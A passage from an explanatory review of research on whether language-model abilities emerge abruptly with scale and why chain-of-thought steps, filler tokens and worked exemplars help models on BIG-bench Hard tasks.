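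The evidence from BIG-bench itself is weaker. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found that more than 92% of the abilities that Wei had labelled emergent appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. But that may be because most of the suite uses those metrics. When Suzgun's team filtered BIG-bench, 78 of the 85 tasks that reached the fourth rule could be marked in one of these two ways, which is also about 92%, according to second-hand counts. The comparison is rough, because those 85 tasks had already passed other filters, and a task that a program can mark by exact match may have a different preferred metric.

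Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo also rescored the LaMDA models with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. In a two-option task, this score is the squared gap between 1 and the probability the model assigned to the right answer. According to Berti and colleagues, the test covered three tasks, one of which hadn't shown a jump under the original metric.

In a further experiment, the researchers produced jumps on purpose. They trained small networks to reconstruct images, and the error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted a reconstruction as a success only if its error was below a chosen cut-off, an "emergent" ability appeared. This shows that a metric can create a jump, but not that it did so on any particular BIG-bench task. The paper does not rule out emergent abilities in language models.

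### Loss on six tasks that later emerged

Wei and colleagues had looked for hidden progress a year earlier on six BIG-bench tasks where LaMDA stayed near chance up to about 27 billion parameters and then improved. Three tasks required written answers (modified arithmetic, transliteration into the phonetic alphabet, and unscrambling words), and the other three were classification tasks. On all six, the loss improved at model sizes where the usual score didn't.

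On the written tasks, the loss fell while nearly every answer was still wrong, which looks like the hidden progress the scoring argument predicts. But the loss also began to fall faster at the model size where the score started rising sharply, so the metric probably doesn't explain the whole change.

The classification results support the argument less. As the smaller models grew, the loss fell for both the right and wrong options. Wei and colleagues explain that larger models gave less extreme probabilities, as the second imaginary model in the table above does. The losses for the right and wrong options diverged only at about the size where accuracy rose. On these three tasks, much of the early improvement in loss seems to have come from a drop in false confidence, with little gain in telling right from wrong. One of the tasks, logical arguments, has only 32 questions, so its curve is noisy.

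Wei and colleagues also tried metrics that give partial credit on three written tasks, and the jumps remained. Two of these metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, measure how much the wording of an answer overlaps with a reference. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo later showed in simulations that both can fall sharply when the error rate per token rises only slightly. BLEU can give zero to a perfect three-word answer, because its score depends on matching runs of four words. Partial credit alone doesn't make a metric smooth, so the jumps under these metrics are weaker evidence against the scoring explanation than they first appear.

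None of the six tasks is on the list of tasks with flat curves, because LaMDA eventually improved on all six. Early signs of progress on these tasks can't show whether the same signs exist on tasks that stayed flat. The direct test would be to plot the loss on web of lies, navigate or multistep arithmetic under answer-only prompting, but the appendix has no such plots.

### The metric was the same under both prompts

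Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo claim that a jump in performance may disappear when the same model outputs are scored with a different metric. The BBH experiment instead kept the metric and changed the prompt, which changed the outputs. On web of lies, the Flan-PaLM model with 62 billion parameters went from 48% to 90% on the same questions. Scoring alone can't explain that difference, because the experimenters marked both sets of answers by the same rule.

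The scoring rule can still affect the shape of either curve. This is most likely in multistep arithmetic, where one wrong digit loses the whole point. With written steps, the scores were 0.8%, 1.2% and 32.8% from the smallest Flan-PaLM to the largest. If each question takes five operations and the pⁿ formula holds, these scores correspond to success rates per operation of about 0.38, 0.41 and 0.80. These rates rise less sharply than the scores, but nearly all of the rise still falls between 62 and 540 billion parameters. The two lower estimates are rough because they rest on two and three correct answers.

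By the same calculation, the largest model's score of 0.4% without written steps would correspond to an accuracy of 0.33 per operation, compared with 0.80 with steps. The metric may have exaggerated the gain from written steps, but the gain per operation was still large.

### Some failures would show up under any metric

A model may also fail because it has too few layers, the stages of computation that it applies one after another, for the task. Wei and colleagues suggested that the number of layers a problem needs might grow at least in proportion to its number of sequential steps. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (Muşat, 2024) studies a task with a provable minimum. The model has to follow a chain of links such as "a = 3, b = a, c = b" and say what c is. With D links, it needs at least log₃(2D) layers, because each layer can at most triple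 the stretch of the chain that a position has information about.

The proof simplifies these networks by assuming that one position can draw on another only if the two already share some information, and that it then receives everything the other position holds. The second assumption makes the task easier for the network, so real models may need more layers than the minimum. Muşat also trained small networks with one to eight layers and found that the later links in a chain were harder to learn and needed more layers. When training rewarded only the final answer, networks of every depth failed on chains of three links, so having enough layers did not guarantee that a network would learn the task.

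Muşat calls this a very strong counterargument to the mirage claim. The proof shows that some abilities can be absent under every metric, which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo hadn't denied, but it doesn't explain the flat BBH tasks. A chain of four links, about the length of the Raymond example, needs at least two layers, and large language models have dozens. If depth was the obstacle on web of lies, the models must have used their layers far less efficiently than the proof allows.

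### Continuous metrics are not always predictable

Schaeffer later qualified the advice to switch to continuous metrics. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) tested five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, it measured how closely the score followed training compute across the models in a family.

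For about 90% of questions on the science benchmark ARC Challenge, the log-probability of the right answer among everything the model could have written had a correlation with compute above 0.75. Dividing the right answer's probability by the total for all the listed options reduced the share of questions above 0.75 to about 40%. Converting the result into a Brier score made little further difference, but converting it into accuracy weakened the relationship again.

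Accuracy depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one, so predicting accuracy requires predicting how all of them will change. For example, a larger model might raise the right answer's probability from 0.10 to 0.20 but raise one wrong answer's probability from 0.05 to 0.30. It would then choose the wrong answer where the smaller model chose the right one, even though the right answer's probability had doubled.

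The models in this study had at most 13 billion parameters and the benchmarks weren't from BIG-bench, so the results aren't direct evidence about the six flat tasks. They do weaken the inference from a smooth loss curve to a hidden ability. The probability of the right answer, taken alone, follows scale most closely, but a multiple-choice score depends on how that probability compares with those of the other options.

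### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Several later studies found abrupt changes under continuous metrics. Berti and colleagues describe work by Du and colleagues (2024), who tracked models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters during training. Performance on some benchmarks stayed near chance until the loss on the training text fell below a threshold, and then rose. Du and colleagues saw the same pattern when they measured performance with the Brier score or the probability of the correct choice.

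Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that doesn't fully fit either side. They trained hundreds of small networks at each size on tasks such as adding long numbers, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups: those that solved problems longer than the ones in training, and those that mostly failed. The share of successful networks grew gradually with size. Someone who trained only one network per size could see a sudden jump or a smooth rise, depending on the seeds.

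The two groups remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the worst loss on any token in the answer. There was also a real minimum size. Single-layer networks never succeeded at the longer additions at any width, and successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers. This minimum could be well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

Training hundreds of large language models would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues used an approximation. They made 80 copies of a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, randomly reset each copy's last attention layer and output layer, and trained it further. When 10% of the training text was multiple-choice questions, some copies scored near 0% on a multiple-choice test because they hadn't learned the answer format, while others scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The split also appeared in the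 loss. A version with 1.5 billion parameters learned the format every time.

The PaLM curves use only one trained model at each of three sizes, so a different random seed might have moved the point at which accuracy rose. But seed variation is a poor explanation for the flat labels as a whole, because GPT-3, LaMDA and PaLM all failed on the same tasks. It also can't explain the effect of written steps, since the same trained model was tested with and without them.

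Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang (2025) analysed 4,569 models on six benchmarks, including BBH, and found no sharp transition on any of them. However, averaging across many kinds of model would blur jumps that occur at different sizes, and an overall BBH score also averages over tasks. The result is therefore compatible with abrupt changes on single tasks such as web of lies.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, such as word length and vocabulary, but these breaks happen during training, so they don't bear directly on a comparison between model sizes. A wider review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence and not others. That seems right, so someone has to check each flat task separately.

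### Telling the explanations apart

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends changing the metric, the prompt and the difficulty of the questions before calling an ability emergent. The same approach works for a flat curve, as long as only one thing changes at a time. Comparing different models on different prompts would leave the cause unclear.

More than one explanation can apply to the same task. On web of lies, the results for the 62-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM suggest that the prompt had been the obstacle, while the 8-billion model gained nothing from written steps and may have been too small. Multistep arithmetic needed both the largest model and the better prompt. The flat tasks still lack data to test the first column of predictions.

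| Explanation | Same answers, continuous metric | Larger model, same prompt and metric | Written steps, same model and metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing scoring hides progress | Steady improvement appears where accuracy was flat | Accuracy leaves chance once the hidden progress is large enough | No gain unless the answers themselves improve |
| The model is too small | Little or no sign of the ability below the required size | Accuracy rises beyond that size | Little or no gain in models below that size |
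| The prompt is poor | Little improvement, because the answers are still mostly guesses | Accuracy stays near chance | Large gain in models that can carry out the steps |

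## Why can written steps help a model that fails when it answers at once?

The same Flan-PaLM model did far better on web of lies when it wrote out its steps than when it answered at once. The usual explanation, called the serial-computation account, concerns how much work a transformer (the type of network all these models use) can do in sequence before it has to answer.

A transformer produces text one token at a time, making one forward pass through a fixed number of layers for each new token. In each layer, a position can use what it and earlier positions computed in the layer below. Each layer can do only a few operations in sequence, so the number of layers limits how many dependent steps a single pass can carry out. A longer question adds more positions to be processed in parallel without adding layers.

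Each token the model writes becomes part of the input, so the next pass can use it from the bottom layer up. A model that writes 50 tokens before its answer makes 50 extra passes, and each can build on what the earlier ones produced.

### Three swaps, with and without steps

Answering the shuffled-objects question about Alice, Bob and Claire takes a short chain of steps. A model that writes out these steps can record who holds what after each swap.

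| After | Alice | Bob | Claire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | yellow | blue | pink |
| Claire and Alice swap | pink | blue | yellow |
| Alice and Bob swap | blue | pink | yellow |
| Claire and Bob swap | blue | yellow | pink |

Each row depends only on the row above it and one swap. The model has to exchange two colours three times and then read Bob's colour from the last row.

A model that answers at once has to produce "yellow" as its first token, so it must work out the combined effect of all three swaps in one forward pass. It could trace Bob's ball backwards. Bob got the ball from Claire in the third swap, Claire wasn't involved in the second, and she got it from Alice in the first. Alice started with yellow. Each lookup depends on the result of the one before, so the lookups would have to happen in successive layers.

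The model could also merge swaps. Together, the first two give Alice the ball that Bob started with, Bob the one that Claire started with, and Claire the one that Alice started with. Adding the third swap gives Bob the ball that Alice started with, which is yellow. This method takes fewer layers when there are many swaps, because the model can merge different pairs of swaps at the same time. For example, three rounds of merging reduce eight swaps to four, then two, then one.

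Under either method, the intermediate results exist only as numbers inside the network. The model must have learned to compute them there during training, and the exemplars in an answer-only prompt don't show it how.

### What the theorems prove

Theorists compare transformers with circuits to state the limit exactly. A circuit is a fixed arrangement of simple gates that an input passes through once, and its depth is the largest number of gates on any path from input to output. Theorists sort problems by the kind of circuit that can solve them as the input gets longer.

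| Class | What it allows |
|---|---|
| AC⁰ | Fixed depth, with AND, OR and NOT gates that can each read any number of inputs. These circuits can't tell whether a long string contains an odd or even number of ones. |
| TC⁰ | The same, plus gates that report whether more than half of their inputs are 1. This makes counting possible. |
| NC¹ | AND, OR and NOT gates with at most two inputs each, but depth that can grow with the logarithm of the input length. |
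| P | Everything an ordinary program can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. |

In the three circuit classes, the number of gates must also stay below some fixed power of the input length. TC⁰ lies inside NC¹. Most researchers believe NC¹ is strictly larger, and several results below assume this, but nobody has proved it.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, start from their earlier result that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰ if it answers without steps. The result assumes that the numbers inside the network have limited precision, with a number of bits that grows only as the logarithm of the input length. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, show that the limit tightens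 to AC⁰ if the number of bits doesn't grow at all. (This is a different Li from the one who led *Chain of Code*.)

The benefit of written steps depends on how their number grows with the length of the input. If it grows only logarithmically, the steps add little. For an input of 1,024 symbols, that might mean ten yes-or-no tokens, which can form only 1,024 different chains. A shallow circuit can try all of these in parallel and keep the consistent one, so Li and colleagues find that the model remains limited to the class of problems it could solve without the steps. Merrill and Sabharwal, who use a slightly different formal model, allow for a small gain but know of no concrete reasoning problem that would benefit.

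Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer can imitate any finite automaton if the number of steps grows in proportion to the input length. A finite automaton is a machine that reads symbols in order and keeps track of which of a fixed set of states it is in. Such a machine can track the three balls, because they have only six possible arrangements and each swap changes one arrangement into another. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. The proofs that steps add this power assume an idealised form of attention and a small change to how layers rescale their inputs.

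Li and colleagues prove a similar result by having each written token record the output of one gate in a circuit. The next pass looks up the two earlier tokens it needs and computes the next gate. A transformer with few layers can therefore evaluate a circuit of any depth, as long as it writes one token per gate.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, studied problems closer to the multistep arithmetic task. The problems were evaluating expressions with nested brackets and solving systems of linear equations, both modulo a prime number so that only finitely many values could occur. If NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, then for any fixed number of layers and any polynomial limit on width, there is a problem size at which no transformer within those limits can give all the right answers directly.

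A transformer with five layers and a fixed width can write out the full solution to an expression of any length by simplifying one operation at a time. Four layers are enough for the equations. Writing the whole derivation demands less of a network than giving only the answer, because each line needs only a little work.

### Does limited depth explain the flat tasks?

The theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, and they require the right answer on every input. BBH questions are short, and a model can score well while missing some of them. So the theorems don't prove that PaLM with 540 billion parameters couldn't track three swaps in a single pass.

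*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the second of these gaps. A problem can lie outside TC⁰ even if a shallow circuit solves it on nearly all inputs. The paper therefore studies the best average accuracy that a shallow circuit can reach, which it calls the task's ceiling. Its main test is to combine a sequence of rearrangements of five objects, each drawn from the 60 that an even number of swaps can produce. As the sequence grows, the ceiling on this task falls to the guessing rate, 1 in 60.

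They also trained small transformers on this task, supplying the correct running result at every position, to measure how many rearrangements a network can track in one pass. Two-layer networks could track about 8, four-layer networks about 30, and eight-layer networks about 110. PaLM has dozens of layers, so it should be deep enough to track three swaps, or even seven, if it had learned to use its layers in the same way.

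The theory is also a poor predictor of which BBH tasks gain from written steps. The table's middle column gives each task's status if its questions could grow to any length. The last column gives the change in accuracy when the largest Flan-PaLM wrote out its steps.

| Task | Could a TC⁰ circuit solve it at any length? | Change with steps, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Web of lies | Yes, by counting | +40 |
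| Navigate | Yes, by adding up turns and distances | +11 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | Yes with three people, no with five or seven unless TC⁰ equals NC¹ | +22 |
| Multistep arithmetic | No, unless TC⁰ equals NC¹ | +32 |
| Boolean expressions | No, unless TC⁰ equals NC¹ | −7 |

Web of lies can be solved by counting, without judging each person in order. If the first person tells the truth, the last person does too whenever the number of people who call someone a liar is even. In the Raymond example there are two, Millicent and Raymond, so Raymond is truthful. TC⁰ circuits can do this counting, yet the task gained more from written steps than any other.

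*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) lists evaluating boolean formulas among the standard problems that a transformer cannot solve without steps. Yet on the boolean expressions task, models scored above chance when they answered at once, and writing out steps lowered the largest Flan-PaLM's score.

For questions this short, the serial-computation account more plausibly describes a limit on what models had learned than a limit on what transformers can do. Flan-PaLM had apparently not learned to count accusations of lying in one pass, but it could evaluate one statement at a time and write down the result. Another transformer of the same depth might solve the web of lies task without writing anything.

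### Small networks trained for the purpose

Experiments on small networks test the account more directly because the researchers control the training. Li and colleagues trained transformers from scratch to compose rearrangements of five objects. Without steps, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, the rate expected from guessing one number out of five. Networks that wrote out the partial results solved the task even with few layers.

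Written steps could also help because they add correct intermediate results to the training data, alongside the final answer. To isolate this effect, the researchers trained other networks to output the partial results at the matching positions of the input, without feeding them back in. These networks got the extra information but no extra passes, and they did much worse on long sequences than the networks that wrote steps.

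He and colleagues found the same pattern with their 60 rearrangements. Networks trained to write the running result reached 100% accuracy at every length up to 128. When the researchers replaced the written steps with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing (1.7%).

A network can have enough layers for a computation and still fail to learn it. He and colleagues also trained networks to write only every second running result, or fewer. All of them did no better than guessing, although four layers can track about 30 rearrangements in one pass when training supplies every running result. The networks that wrote fewer results probably had enough layers to combine two rearrangements but never learned to do it.

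A second experiment is less convincing as a test of depth. The researchers gave the same problem in words to Qwen3 models, open models from Alibaba that write long reasoning before they answer. The prompt described an object and a series of rotations, and the model had to name the final orientation. With its full reasoning, the 32-billion-parameter version scored 62% on four rotations and 29% on eight. With filler or no reasoning, no model scored above 3% at any length.

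He and colleagues say this agrees with their theorem. But without reasoning, the models did just as badly on two other sets of rearrangements that shallow circuits can handle at any length, and they failed on as few as four rotations. A limit that applies only to long sequences can't explain either result. More likely, the models hadn't learned to do several unfamiliar lookups in one pass.

### Dots, bare equations and late reasoning

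Written steps give the model more tokens to compute with, make the calculation explicit, and may help it retrieve relevant knowledge. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* tests these possible explanations separately, using LaMDA with 137 billion parameters and PaLM with 540 billion on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

In the first variant, the exemplars had a row of dots in place of the reasoning, one dot for each character in the equation that solves the problem. Accuracy stayed about the same as with answer-only prompting, although the dots should have helped if the models only needed more tokens before the answer. Li and colleagues say their theory explains this result. A dot records no intermediate result, so the next pass has nothing new to use.

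The experiment used few dots, though. The equation 5 + 2 × 3 = 11 has 14 characters with spaces, so a problem of this size gets 14 dots, while a written solution usually takes several sentences. The experiment doesn't show what effect a few hundred dots would have had.

In the second variant, the models wrote only an equation before the answer. This helped little on GSM8K but improved accuracy on test sets with one-step or two-step problems. An easy problem translates almost directly into an equation. For a harder one, the model has to work out what the equation should be, and if it can write nothing else, it has to do that work in the forward passes that produce the equation.

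The third variant put the reasoning after the answer. If the steps in the exemplars worked mainly by helping the model recall relevant knowledge, they should have helped there too, but accuracy again stayed about the same as with answer-only prompting. This fits the serial account, because the model has already given its answer when the reasoning begins.

All three results come from word problems. The paper doesn't report them for web of lies, shuffled objects or any other flat BBH task. The results also can't show whether the model learned its method from the exemplars or already had it.

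He and colleagues ran a related test on newer models that write long reasoning by default. They let each model finish its reasoning, altered the text, and then made the model answer at once. Replacing the reasoning with filler lowered four models' accuracy by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of math problems. Shuffling the sentences of the reasoning changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, but shuffling its tokens lowered accuracy as much as removing the reasoning.

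Sentence order seems to matter little when the model gives its answer, because one of the sentences usually contains the answer and the model only has to find it. The first half of Qwen3-32B's reasoning on AIME 2024, a competition test, already contained the answer for 38% of the problems, and the model got 33% right when given only that half. The model had mostly finished the sequential work by the time it gave its answer.

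### Filler tokens can help with parallel work

The dots experiment did not settle whether a transformer can ever use empty tokens. Pfau and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 34 million parameters on a puzzle in which dots should help. The input is a list of digit pairs, and the network must determine whether it contains three pairs whose first digits add up to a multiple of 10 and whose second digits do too. For example, 10, 73 and 27 qualify because both sums are 10.

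The network reached 100% accuracy with dots between the question and the answer. Without the dots, its accuracy stayed low on longer lists, even after five times as many training steps. The dots help because the work divides into independent parts. The network can add one pair of entries at each dot's position, and its next layer can search the list for a third entry that matches any of the sums.

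This is consistent with the theorems, because dots give the network more positions in each layer but add no layers and carry no results back to the bottom one. Pfau and colleagues point out that a transformer with filler stays within TC⁰ as long as the number of dots is at most polynomial in the input length. So dots can't replace written steps when each step depends on the result of the previous one.

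It was also hard to train the networks to use the dots. Training had to include written solutions that split the problem into the same independent parts. When later steps in those solutions depended on earlier ones, as they tend to in human reasoning, the networks didn't learn to use the dots. Pfau and colleagues cite earlier tests in which two commercial models from 2023, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with filler on ordinary benchmarks.

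Larger models have since begun to benefit from filler tokens without special training. Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens* describes tests in which Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer fairly easy competition mathematics questions without any reasoning. Putting a count such as "1 2 3" between the question and the answer raised its accuracy from 45% to 51%. Repeating the question several times had a similar effect. Accuracy was still about 50% without the text that explained the filler, so the explanation probably did not cause the gain.

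Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can do 2 hop and 3 hop* reports large gains from both methods for the most capable models on questions that chain two or three facts together. In one result, 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-fact questions from 18% to 34%. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) cite this result in *Reading Between the Dots* and also test two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. The table shows accuracy without and with filler, in per cent.

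| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add a given number to one remembered fact | 54 → 72 | |
| Add two remembered facts | 21 → 24 | 27 → 36 |
| Last letter of a name that the model must first recall | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| Solve a chain of equations | 31 → 61 | 18 → 36 |

The gains are not universal. Another very large model, Qwen 3 480B, improved slightly on the letter task but not on addition. Filler placed before the question did not help the models in these tests. In a transformer of this kind, a position can use only what comes before it, so the model can't process the question at filler positions that precede it. The same restriction may explain why repeating a question helps, since even the first positions in the second copy can use the whole first copy.

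Brauer and colleagues also translated the models' internal values at each layer into the tokens they pointed to. On the equations, the intermediate values appeared across the filler positions in the same order of layers as in a single pass without filler. When the model wrote its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. The researchers conclude that filler spreads one pass over more positions and does not imitate written steps. The models use the values stored at the filler positions. When they copied those values from one addition question into another, the first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking.

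These results suggest that the finding from the 2022 dots experiment is specific to LaMDA, PaLM and short rows of dots. They don't show that more filler would have let those models solve the BBH tasks that did not improve with scale, because none of these studies tested that.

### Sequential work without words

If written steps help because they give a model extra passes, the model should also gain from latent reasoning, in which it feeds its internal values back in and continues the sequential computation without writing any text.

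Fan, Svete and Lee (2026) report in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* that earlier latent reasoning methods, which replace written steps with internal computation, matched written steps in small models but fell behind above 1 billion parameters, and the gap grew with model size. Their own method, LOTUS, inserts blank positions between the question and the answer and runs them through the whole model several times. Training pushes each blank position towards the matching token of a written solution. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy on GSM8K came within one point of the same model trained to write its steps, and the reasoning phase took less than half as long.

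This partly supports the serial account, since the looped passes supplied extra depth without the model writing out its reasoning. Training it still required human-readable solutions. The models it was compared with were also trained on such solutions, so the result doesn't show that PaLM could have reasoned this way from a prompt.

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, found that latent reasoning can break down as the number of steps grows. They used an earlier method, CODI, to train a three-layer model on a repeated calculation that multiplies the current number by the next input, adds 1, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 50. They could find the intermediate results inside the model when there were two or three steps, but from four steps on they could usually find only the last one or two.

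The modulus also made a difference. Multiplying by 10 and keeping the remainder modulo 50 leaves only five possible results, which makes much of the earlier calculation irrelevant. With a prime modulus, multiplying by any number except zero loses no information, and the model's accuracy dropped and its intermediate results became hard or impossible to find. Swapping balls resembles the prime case because one can always undo a swap, so a model that tracks all the balls can't simplify the task by discarding their earlier positions.

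Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* builds on a proposal to measure how much sequential work a model can do without showing it. The measure is the length of the longest path through the computation that doesn't pass through something readable, such as a written token. Filler barely lengthens this path in an ordinary transformer, but each repeated pass through the layers does lengthen it.

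Written reasoning seems to account for most of the gains since GPT-4, according to Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The paper tracks how long people need for the tasks that models can do without written reasoning. This time has doubled about half as often as an earlier study found for software tasks with written reasoning. The two trends come from different kinds of task, so the ratio is only approximate.

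### Why small models gain nothing

Extra passes help only if the model uses them to write correct steps. Small models can imitate the form of a worked solution and still get its content wrong. Suppose a model mixes up Bob's and Claire's colours after the first swap, and writes that Alice has the pink ball, Bob the yellow one and Claire the blue one. Even if every line reads well and the remaining two swaps are carried out perfectly, the model will wrongly conclude that Bob ends up with the blue ball.

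Writing out the steps helps because each step gets at least one full pass through the model, which can make it much more reliable. Errors still add up: if all n steps have to be right and each has an independent probability p of being right, the whole chain is right with probability pⁿ. A model that still gets many steps wrong has more chances to fail in a long chain, and each written mistake becomes input for everything after it.

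The original chain-of-thought experiments show that answers depend closely on the written steps. The researchers read 50 GSM8K solutions in which the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA had reached the right answer, and the reasoning was sound throughout in 48. Among 50 solutions with wrong answers, 46% were almost right, with a minor error such as a miscalculation or a missing step. The other 54% had serious errors of understanding or were incoherent. Written reasoning also helped more on problems that needed more work. With it, the largest GPT and PaLM models more than doubled their scores on GSM8K, but on single-step problems it barely helped or lowered scores.

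Small models fail at writing out steps even though they have enough layers to do it. Feng and colleagues show that five layers are enough to write out arithmetic solutions of any length, and the small networks in the rearrangement experiments learned to write perfect steps with four. Those networks were trained on one task with a fixed format. A general model has to learn to write steps just as reliably from ordinary text, then do so on a task it knows only from the prompt. Longer training can help with this even without more parameters, as a comparison of the two 62-billion-parameter models on multistep arithmetic shows.

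## Did the worked examples draw out a skill or teach one?

The BBH exemplars demonstrated how to solve the task, as well as prompting a model to write before it answered. The web of lies exemplar works through one person at a time. Vina says that Jerry tells the truth, and an earlier step established that he does, so Vina is truthful too. Three such solutions give the model a complete algorithm, so the large gain on this task might come from instruction in the prompt.

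The same is true of dyck languages, the bracket-closing task. Cohen and Cohen (2024), in *Watch Your Steps*, rewrote the BBH exemplars as sequences of named steps that closely follow the original solutions. Their steps for dyck languages are the standard method a programmer would use, and include checking whether a bracket is an opening one and updating a list of brackets that are still open.

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* raised this concern in January 2022 about two artificial tasks: joining the last letters of the words in a name, and working out whether a coin is still heads up after several people have either flipped it or left it alone. PaLM with 540 billion parameters solved nearly all of these questions when it wrote out its steps. The researchers call them "toy tasks" because "perfect solution structures are already provided" by the exemplars,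 so the model only has to repeat the steps with new symbols.

Small models failed even when the prompt showed them how to solve the task. After seeing examples with two-word names, large models solved some questions with three- or four-word names, and did so more often as model size increased. They couldn't have done this just by copying a fixed pattern. But neither result rules out that the examples taught the skill, since a model needs some ability to learn from a demonstration and apply it to a longer case.

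Cohen and Cohen argue that exemplars can teach a strategy. They tested a Claude Sonnet model from 2024 on all 23 tasks and read its wrong solutions in a sample of 30 questions per task. In 22% of these wrong solutions, no step had a clearly wrong result, but the model had put the steps together wrongly, most often by copying a value from the wrong place. Such errors were most common in dyck languages, where they made 23% of all solutions wrong. Across tasks, they were more frequent when the sequence of steps varied a lot between questions (r = 0.51), but had almost no relation to the number of steps (r = 0.04). One would expect this if the model has to infer the algorithm from three demonstrations, although 30 questions per task give only rough error rates.

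### Exemplars with illogical reasoning

If exemplars work by teaching correct reasoning, exemplars with bad reasoning should help much less. One 2022 study found that they helped almost as much, and another found that replacing the details of a problem with abstract or unfamiliar ones usually did no harm. Critics replied that the studies used few tasks, and fairly easy ones. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore tested exemplars with bad reasoning on all the BBH tasks.

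They could afford to test only one model and chose Codex. It answered the questions with three kinds of exemplars: answers only, valid reasoning, and illogical reasoning. For the valid exemplars, they corrected the mistakes they had found in the originals. For the illogical ones, they rewrote the reasoning to be invalid but still reach the right answer. They wrote each illogical exemplar once and didn't adjust it to improve the scores.

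One illogical exemplar for date understanding states that if tomorrow is 11/12/2019, then today is 11/12/2018. The one for boolean expressions evaluates "not ( ( not not True ) )" by first reducing "not not True" to "not True", on the grounds that English doesn't permit multiple negatives. It then drops another "not" for the same reason and reaches the right answer, False, only because the two mistakes cancel out.

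Examples with valid steps gave the highest average accuracy, examples with illogical steps came close behind, and answer-only prompting came last. The paper's text reports this order but not the averages or the gaps between them. The order didn't hold on every task.

The boolean example suggests why this result favours the view that exemplars draw out an existing skill. A model that had learned the exemplar's rule would reduce "not not True" to "not True" and answer False instead of True, and it would make this mistake on many questions. If Codex did well on such questions anyway, it must have applied a rule it had already learned, not the one in the prompt. The overall averages don't show whether this happened on boolean expressions.

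However, the illogical exemplars still taught something. The boolean one begins with the correct order of operations, works from the inner brackets outwards, and ends with a valid step. An illogical exemplar for web of lies could take the people in the right order but give a bad reason for each conclusion. If the model mainly lacked the idea of taking one person at a time, that exemplar would still teach it. *Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2024) similarly found that models imitate the format of the exemplars and combine it with their own understanding of the question.

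The experiment therefore counts against the idea that Codex learned its rules of inference from the prompt. It doesn't show whether Codex learned from the prompt how to divide up the problem. That can only be tested by removing the exemplars altogether.

### One sentence instead of exemplars

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) replaced the worked examples with the sentence "Let's think step by step," after which the model wrote its reasoning. They then fed this reasoning back to the model with a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is" and recorded the answer.

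They tested two tasks that are also in BBH, using OpenAI's text-davinci-002. On tracking shuffled objects with three objects, accuracy was 31.3% without the sentence, about the same as guessing (33%), and 52.4% with it. On date understanding, the sentence raised accuracy from 49.3% to 67.5%.

The first result is the best evidence that a model already had some skill at one of the flat tasks. The added sentence mentions neither balls nor swaps, so the model had to come up with the method itself. It still got almost half of the questions wrong. Kojima and colleagues don't report the same model's score on this task with worked exemplars, so we can't tell how much more those would have helped.

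They do make this comparison on GSM8K and on MultiArith, another set of school mathematics problems. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Prompt for text-davinci-002 | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| Eight answer-only exemplars | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| "Let's think step by step", no exemplars | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| Eight exemplars with steps | 93.0 | 48.7 |

The single sentence raised accuracy above the question-only score by about four-fifths as much as the worked exemplars did. Without steps, accuracy on these problems rose slowly or not at all as models grew, but with the sentence it rose steeply for GPT-3, InstructGPT and PaLM. Small models again gained little. Accuracy can therefore rise steeply with scale without worked exemplars, at least in school mathematics.

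The wording of the prompt made a large difference. Kojima and colleagues tried nine phrases that encourage reasoning, and accuracy on MultiArith ranged from 45.7% to 78.7%. Accuracy was 18.8% with "Don't think. Just feel." and 15.5% with "Abrakadabra!", so the gains didn't come from simply adding text before the answer.

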